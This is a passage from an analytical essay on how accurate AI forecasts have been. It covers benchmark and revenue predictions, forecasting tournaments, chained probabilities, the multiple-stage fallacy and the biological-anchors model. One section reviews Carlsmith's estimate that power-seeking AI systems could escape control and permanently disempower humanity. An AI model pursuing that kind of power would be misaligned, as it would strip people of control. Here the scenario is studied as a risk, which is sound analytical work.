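| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 | 58% |
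| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 73% |

The fifth column puts the misses on a common scale, where 1 means that the quantity changed exactly as much as the median forecaster expected. On that scale, the forecasts of the two consequences were the furthest off, in opposite directions. Revenue grew more than twice as much as expected, and public concern hardly changed.

The last column uses the ranges that some respondents gave, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of the benchmark ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone's range for a question is tested against the same outcome, and there were only seven outcomes. The ranges for Cybench also contained the answer slightly less often than those for public concern.

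The revenue result also depends on the scale. Revenue tends to multiply, so it makes sense to compare the growth in logarithms, and then the 2.3 becomes 1.5, which lies between OSWorld and Cybench. Much of the remaining error came from bad data. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. If people simply multiplied the number they saw, the miss splits into two parts:

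$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40$$

The first factor comes from the outdated figure, and the second from expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew about 4.8-fold. So an up-to-date figure would have removed about half of the error. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, had predicted $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she must have reached that number by multiplying the survey's figure.

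The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. A higher rating requires both a more capable model and a company willing to publish it. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question.

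The reasons people gave are more informative than the score. On weapons, many doubted that models could give novices much useful help, so they were wrong about ability rather than about the company. On Cybench, which looks like a question about ability alone, some also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny, and their mistake was in that added prediction.

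Even the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, and the overall median fell between the two.

The AI Futures Project had the opposite result for the same year, forecasting revenue more accurately than AI ability even though the revenue question involved a longer chain of guesses. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The prediction for OpenAI's annualized revenue, $18 billion, was close to the actual figure, which Lifland and Kokotajlo put at about $20 billion.

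An older set of forecasts covers more questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved AI questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasts over longer horizons were no less accurate, even within a category, but the comparison was mostly between horizons of under a year and about two years.

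Although this fits the idea that AI's test scores rise quickly while its effects lag, forecasters erred in opposite directions on benchmark scores and on the amount of computation a dollar buys, which is about as direct a technical measure. A Metaculus employee asked Prieto whether the differences between categories were real or a statistical artefact. In later contests, forecasters again underestimated benchmark scores, but their optimism about economic quantities did not recur, at least for revenue.

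### One-link forecasts that failed badly

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks on the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. The score rose more than seven times as much as they had predicted, a far worse miss than any in the AI Digest survey, even though the question had only one link and looked ten months ahead.

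The new record came from a single release, Google's Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate. A smooth-looking trend in scores is made of a few releases like this one, so the accuracy of an annual forecast can depend heavily on when a company publishes. On another test, which measured whether image-recognition models resist deliberately misleading pictures, the score was lower than forecast, at 66.6% rather than 70.4%.

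Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecasts, and both results fell well inside his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for the general-knowledge test MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters gave. Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had named most of the sources of improvement in advance but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too.

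Forecasts with longer horizons had more room for error. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

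Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of his fellow panellists expected. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists surveyed between 20 April and 11 May forecast the longest task time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The group medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

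The largest error concerned famous open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

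That claim has a causal depth of one, but the link seemed to need insight, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and people had nothing to extrapolate it from. Causal depth doesn't measure how hard each link is to judge.

Todd gives two reasons for his inaccurate forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a curve that starts out exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score 2% may be only a few doublings from half solved.

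Progress on FrontierMath, task time horizons and open problems came earlier than forecast because models improved faster than before. The forecasts all failed for this reason, so as evidence they are closer to one large miss than to many separate ones.

### Forecasts further down the chain

Forecasts of money and use were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which described unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. (Todd may have overshot on revenue, with a median of $225 billion for the leading developers at the end of 2026.)

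These errors probably aren't independent of the errors about ability. Better models sell more, so someone who underestimates how good models will be will tend to underestimate sales too, even if they understand customers perfectly.

Forecasters did well on the last link in the chain, AI's effect on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this was a safe prediction, much like predicting no recession.

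Outside AI, the tournament's forecasts for two climate technologies were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Someone has to finance, build and run each plant, and a delay at any stage leaves the year's total near zero. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

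Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar gradient among tasks. In January she chose five kinds of task and, for each, described an easier version that she thought AI was 80% likely to manage by the end of the year and a harder one that she thought 20% likely. She scored the predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models. Mathematics was far ahead. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions. She counted her harder mathematics forecast, a publishable paper written from scratch, as beaten in spirit, though AI's poor writing left it unclear whether the literal forecast had been met. Models had also finished a Pokémon game.

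Logistics was roughly on track, meaning that little had changed. It was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Cotra expects unreliability and poor judgement to matter most in a real project of that size. A wedding also depends on a chain of steps, since the venue, the caterer and the guests all have to reply, and one bad decision can spoil otherwise good work.

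Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the figure for work in general may be lower.

Predictions that all look the same distance ahead help to separate the effect of time from the effect of depth, meaning the number of guesses a forecast depends on. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. With half credit for those that were partly right, predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry (products, adoption and what companies would do), 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

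Ranking the topics by depth would put research above industry, but industry scored higher. The low scores for geopolitics and investment fit the hypothesis better, because a merger or an export rule needs several parties to act within the year. But those two topics had only four predictions each. If all four topics were equally hard, these two would have so few full successes by chance about 8% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for singling them out after seeing their results. The writers also grade their own predictions and deliberately avoid safe ones.

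Many predictions they had marked wrong came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

### Skill, simple rules and distant risks

In the existential-risk tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extrapolating the trend. The tournament's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast is weak, and there is no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

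The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. However, a no-change forecast would have done very badly on the olympiad question.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, so neither people who consider AI an existential threat nor people who dismiss it can cite the tournament as proof of better judgement. However, with 38 questions, mostly about subjects other than AI, only a large difference would have shown up.

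### The results by horizon and depth

Sorting the main results means counting the links in each forecast, which is a matter of judgement. In the count used below, a benchmark score has one link, a better model. Revenue has a second, because customers must pay. For public concern to rise, AI must also affect people's lives enough that they rank it above every other national problem.

| Forecast | Horizon | Depth | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
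|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | 8 months | 1 | 3–3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |
| MATH score, June 2022 | 10 months | 1 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 1 year | 1 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 1 year | 1 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 16 months | 1 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
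| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 3 years | 1 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| OpenAI raises its weapons rating in 2025 | 1 year | 2 | 30% chance | Happened | Too low |
| Developers' revenue, end of 2025 | 1 year | 2 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | 1 year | 3 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Carbon capture from air, 2024 | 2 years | 3 | 0.32 or 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt | Too high |
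| Large effect on GDP or jobs by late 2026 | 19 months | 4 or more | Not expected | None | Right |

The table shows that a short chain does not make a forecast accurate. Several of the worst results are for one-link claims with horizons under a year and a half. On all of these questions, people correctly predicted the direction of change, but on most they were badly wrong about its size. Some long forecasts held up well, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the next five years.

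The direction of the errors looks more consistent. Forecasters mostly expected too little from the early links and too much from the later ones, perhaps because people underestimate how fast models improve and overestimate how fast the rest of the world reacts. That is a reasonable guess, but only two rows support the second half of it, and one of them isn't about AI. SWE-bench is evidence against the first half, since forecasters expected too much progress on it.

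The two kinds of forecast also differ in ways other than depth that could affect their accuracy. Benchmark scores are public and recent, whereas the revenue forecasters started from a figure that was months old. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects did worse partly because people had less good data to extrapolate. A test score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast of it can be, but revenue has no such ceiling. The way questions are chosen also matters. Benchmark designers choose problems that current models fail, so scores have room to rise, while the *State of AI Report* looks for events that would surprise people.

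Each extra link makes a claim less likely, but someone who gives a ten-link claim a 1% chance may be forecasting it very well. Long chains make forecasts inaccurate only when people are too confident that every link will hold, and hardly any of the resolved questions record a confident forecast of that kind. Nobody in the table gave a high probability to AI cutting employment by 2026, for example. These results therefore show that predictions based on short chains can be badly wrong, but they barely test how often confident predictions based on long chains come true.

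### What a cleaner test would need

A better test would vary only the depth of the forecasts, meaning the number of steps in the reasoning behind each one. It could ask the same people a series of progressively deeper questions about the same technology on the same date. For law firms in 2028, the questions might cover a model's score on a legal test, then the share of firms that use AI for most of their drafting, and then the number of lawyers employed. Other people, with no stake in the answers, would count the steps before anyone knew the results, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a failed forecast had been deep.

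All the rungs would need starting figures of similar age and quality. To make scores comparable across rungs, the organisers could divide each forecaster's penalty by that of a simple rule for the same quantity, as Celasun and colleagues did for growth. Forecasters would then get no credit for predicting that GDP will carry on as usual. At each rung, forecasters should also give a conditional forecast that assumes the previous rung has been reached. If the final forecast fails, these conditional forecasts would show whether they misjudged the model or the customers. In the AI Digest survey, only the written explanations showed this.

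The test would have to be large. Suppose the Brier penalty on the last rung is worse than on the first by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies from ladder to ladder with a standard deviation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.3}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 280$$

ladders with independent outcomes. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are a long way from the handful of outcomes in the AI Digest survey. Ladders about AI alone wouldn't be independent either, since one burst of progress would move all of them. The set would have to include other technologies and other periods.

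AI forecasters may make this affordable. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, to observe the range of outcomes and measure what the change caused. The same method could test forecasts of outcomes one, three or six links after a change, with thousands of replays of each. The results might not carry over from a game to an economy.

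The next large set of answers about the real economy is due in 2030, when the tournament's medium-term questions resolve. These include questions on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

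## Combining the probabilities of a chain

After giving each link in a chain a probability, a forecaster has to combine these into one probability for the final outcome. The arithmetic is simple, but the link probabilities are easy to get wrong, and Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

### The chain rule

For a chain with three links, A, B and C,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

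The probability that every link in a chain holds is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link, assuming all the links before it have held. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any events. A forecaster can use the links' ordinary probabilities only if the links are independent, meaning that learning whether some held wouldn't change the chance of the others.

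Five independent links at 80% each give $0.8^5$, or 33%. Every step is likely, but the chain will probably fail.

Now suppose that the links share a common cause, such as the general pace of AI progress. In half of the plausible worlds progress is fast and each link has a 99% chance, and in the other half it is slow and each has a 61% chance. Each link still averages 80%, but the chain comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.61^5) \approx 0.52$$

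The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates along the way. The first link has an 80% chance of holding. If it holds, a fast world becomes more likely, so the second link's chance rises to 85%. As each further link holds, the chance of the next one rises to 89%, then 92%, then 94%. After four links have held, the probability of a fast world has risen from 50% to 87%.

The 52% is an average of the chain's 95% chance in the fast world and its 8% chance in the slow one. Finding out which world we are in would improve the forecast far more than refining the estimate for any one link.

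If a forecaster knows only that each link has an 80% chance overall, the chain's probability could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the links always succeed or fail together, and zero if in every case exactly one link fails. The same development can also make one link more likely and another less likely. In the chain for law firms, a very capable model makes the first link more likely to hold, but it might also frighten lawyers into seeking stricter rules, which would make the third less likely.

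### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%.

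By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*: someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He thinks it goes wrong in three ways:

- People don't condition properly. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a candidate who had just won four stages. Even people who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough about a surprise they are only imagining.
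- They forget that the outcome can happen without some of the stages. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed the sixth stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look unlikely.

The last problem can affect careful forecasters in particular. If an outcome really has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten links, each link needs a probability of about 99%. A forecaster who has read about overconfidence and never gives a link more than 90% will get at most 35% for the outcome.

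Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. By March the market odds reflected his margins of victory and which rivals were left, as well as the fact that he had passed four stages.

Correcting only the last two stages would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. Silver later suggested that he should have started at 10–12%. Wang (2016) discusses this figure in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. If the last two stages together had a 75% chance, each of the first four would need about 63% for the forecast to reach 12%. So moderate errors at every stage can make the final forecast nearly eight times too low.

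Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver also acknowledged the percentages were subjective odds and did not come from a statistical model. Silver thought he had too little history to build a model, because the present nomination system dates only from 1972. Wang replies that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. If so, the six stages drew attention away from better evidence.

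### Is it really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, someone quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project Tetlock helped run, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

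That is only one person's memory, but it fits what Bosse and colleagues found, which is that subquestions slightly improved AI models' forecasts. The equation is always true, so the answer can be wrong only if an input is wrong or the outcome can happen without one of the links.

Good probabilities are hard to get, though. One commenter noted that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason that also improved the odds at most of the later steps, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Few people could adjust each of the roughly 30 probabilities on Kaufman's list for everything before it.

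### When a story sounds too likely

People who don't multiply the probabilities tend to overestimate how likely a chain is. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break.

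This is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. The invasion makes the story easier to imagine by giving the break a cause, but it also adds another event that has to happen.

A forecaster commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggests that this is why decomposition helps in geopolitics. People who see an armed clash are too quick to expect war. Their estimate usually falls when they ask how often a clash leads to mobilisation and how often mobilisation leads to war.

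Whether a probability is likely to be too high or too low depends on how someone estimated it. A gut feeling about a detailed scenario is probably too high, while multiplying many cautious guesses probably gives a number that is too low. According to the comment about geopolitics, listing several plausible routes to an outcome can also mislead, by making the outcome seem almost certain.

### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

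*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known multi-step estimate about AI. It estimates the probability that AI systems that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The report divides this outcome into a series of premises and gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

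| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
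| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith acknowledged that his result was unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

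Small changes in the premises' probabilities can produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points and making the sixth certain gives 13%, while lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their probability for the third premise is 40% or 50%, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of two or three even for someone who accepts the whole argument.

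The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks that multiplying the probabilities of the steps made Carlsmith's 5% estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will end up near 1 in $2^n$, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these two figures.

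Carlsmith had anticipated this and included a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These again come to about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions agree. Soares's own numbers are a better test, since he chose them quickly and didn't reconcile them. They came to 77% in three steps and 69% in six. Splitting the argument therefore lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, far less than the gap between 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about AI. For example, Soares gave 95% to the premise that building safe systems is difficult, while Carlsmith gave it 35%.

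Soares makes a better point when he suggests writing survival as a chain too. Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, but any one of them was enough, so the calculation was the same. If humanity instead needs all of at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture, illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival.

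Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He is right, and the objection applies to both chains. Each gives only a minimum probability for its outcome, because the outcome could also happen in ways the chain leaves out. Together, 5% and 22.5% leave 72.5% of the probability for the forecaster to assign. Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland raises a similar concern, that asking how to avoid a catastrophe leads people to lower estimates than asking how to reach a safe state.

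Carlsmith replied to Soares that when premises share a common cause, a good argument should make that cause a premise of its own. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an exceptionally effective campaigner, the forecaster should first estimate the probability that he was, then allow for the chance that he could win even if he wasn't. For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the common cause could be a very fast increase in capabilities or general incompetence in society's response. He was also considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI might be much closer to losing control altogether.

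But Carlsmith defends breaking arguments into separate premises. Some claims are true only if many things happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Stating such a claim as one premise would only hide how many things it requires.

The advance of AI since 2021 has made the first premise look much more likely. Setting its probability to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the result to 8%. But the others should probably change too, because if such AI arrives earlier, there is less time to make it safe. Soares said he would give much better odds if it came after 2070. Carlsmith's figure is best read as a rough judgement that the risk is too large to ignore, and it is too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 3% from one of 30%.

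### Chains of quantities

Many forecasts multiply amounts instead of probabilities. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu's calculation of AI's effect on growth multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the savings on each. Adding factors to such a product makes the answer more uncertain but doesn't push it towards zero.

Suppose that a forecast is the product of four factors, and that each is typically wrong by a factor of two in one direction or the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the errors are independent, their variances add. With $n$ factors that each have a typical error of $s$ in logarithms, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the total error is

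$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a chain has four probabilities, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, which is an error of $s$ on a log scale. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The total error is then $2s$, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of $2^2$, or four. If the errors all move together, the total is $4s$ and the product is wrong by a factor of sixteen. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors gives a factor of about nine.

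Estimates have correlated errors when they come from the same data or when one person's general caution affects all of them. A forecaster who thinks AI is overrated may lower every estimate a little, and each adjustment will look harmless.

An error in a growth rate is worse than an error in the starting amount, because it compounds. If someone underestimates the present amount of computing power by half, next year's forecast will also be too low by half. If they underestimate the yearly growth factor by half, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 32 after five years.

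### The biological-anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors ran into this problem. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using comparisons with biology such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She then projected when developers would have that much. In simplified form, if training needs $R$ units of effective compute, developers start with $C_0$, and the amount grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

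$$T = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g}$$

The model's estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was around the 2050s. Critics mostly attacked $R$, and some of the anchors were strange. One was the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, estimated from nematode worms alone because the other animals hardly changed the total.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the anchors hardly mattered. The extreme ones cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. The trouble was in $g$. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra, and of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data and projections:

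| Yearly growth | Assumed | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Closing a trillion-fold gap would take 22 years if growth were 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it were 10.7-fold. Making $R$ ten times larger would add only one or two years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth.

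Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a paper on image recognition, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because progress on a narrow, well-defined task might be unusually fast. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. The model's smaller errors also made the forecast later, which made the result worse.

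When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because correcting two parameters would have produced a very good forecast. That is a little generous, since nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right, and the many people who now expect a similar date could be wrong. Alexander also acknowledges that the anchors may have averaged out by luck.

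Cotra let readers vary the inputs, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, where it should have used ranges. Readers who varied the other inputs could not see how much the forecast depended on those two.

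Growth in computing power and improvement in algorithms may not be independent either. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from methods that help more as computing power increases. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar pattern in chess. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, but no realistic amount of computing power would have brought the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015. If better algorithms depend on more computing power, anyone who underestimates the growth of one will probably underestimate the other, and the errors will multiply instead of cancelling.

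### A checking routine

The chain for law firms can show how to check a combined estimate. The figures below are invented, and fast and slow AI progress are assumed to be equally likely.

| Link | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95% | 50% |
| Reliable product | 90% | 50% |
| Permission and cost | 80% | 70% |
| Adoption | 70% | 40% |
| Firms employ fewer lawyers | 50% | 30% |
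| The fall reaches a tenth | 50% | 30% |
| **Whole chain** | **12%** | **0.6%** |

1. **Condition each link on the ones before it.** It helps to imagine a news report that the earlier links have held, and to ask what else would probably be true in that world.
2. **Separate the common causes.** Multiply within each scenario, and only then take the average. Here that gives 6%. Averaging the two columns link by link and then multiplying gives 3%, which is too low by about half.
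3. **Change the number of links.** Merge some and split others, then estimate again without looking at the first set of numbers. If the answer changes a lot, at least one of the probabilities is wrong.
4. **Write a chain for the opposite outcome.** The two results are both minimums, so decide how to divide whatever probability is left. For law firms, some of it belongs to other routes, such as a slump in demand.
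5. **Compare the result with a direct estimate or a base rate.** The Metaculus forecasts implied a chance below 25% that the number of lawyers would fall by a tenth for any reason, which is compatible with 6% for this chain alone.
6. **Vary every input, including the ones that seem settled.** Raising the chance of fast progress from 50% to 80% brings the result to about 10%. So does raising the last link in the fast world from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who studied only AI progress would miss an equally important question, which is how much extra legal work people would buy if it became cheaper.

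## Looking for several routes to the same outcome

A chain of guesses describes only one way its outcome could happen. If there are many others, people can sometimes predict the outcome without knowing how it will happen. A commuter who can drive, cycle or take the bus will probably get to work tomorrow even if the car won't start, though heavy snow could rule out all three.

### Adding up the routes

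An outcome with several routes fails to happen only if every route fails. For three routes A, B and C,

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } B \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } C \mid \text{neither } A \text{ nor } B)$$

The chain rule also applies to failures. If three independent routes to an outcome each have a 50% chance of success, all three fail with probability $0.5^3$, so at least one succeeds with probability 87.5%.

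Now suppose that each route still has a 50% chance overall, but all three need the same prerequisite, which is 60% likely. If the prerequisite holds, each route works with probability 0.5/0.6, or five in six, and the total is

$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3\right) \approx 0.597$$

Adding more routes of this kind can never raise the answer above 60%. (If 50% is instead each route's chance *given* the prerequisite, the total is 52.5%.)

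The general formula gives the same result if the forecaster lowers the remaining routes' chances after each failure. If the first route fails, the prerequisite probably doesn't hold, so the second route's chance drops from 50% to 17%. If the second fails too, the third route's chance is 3%.

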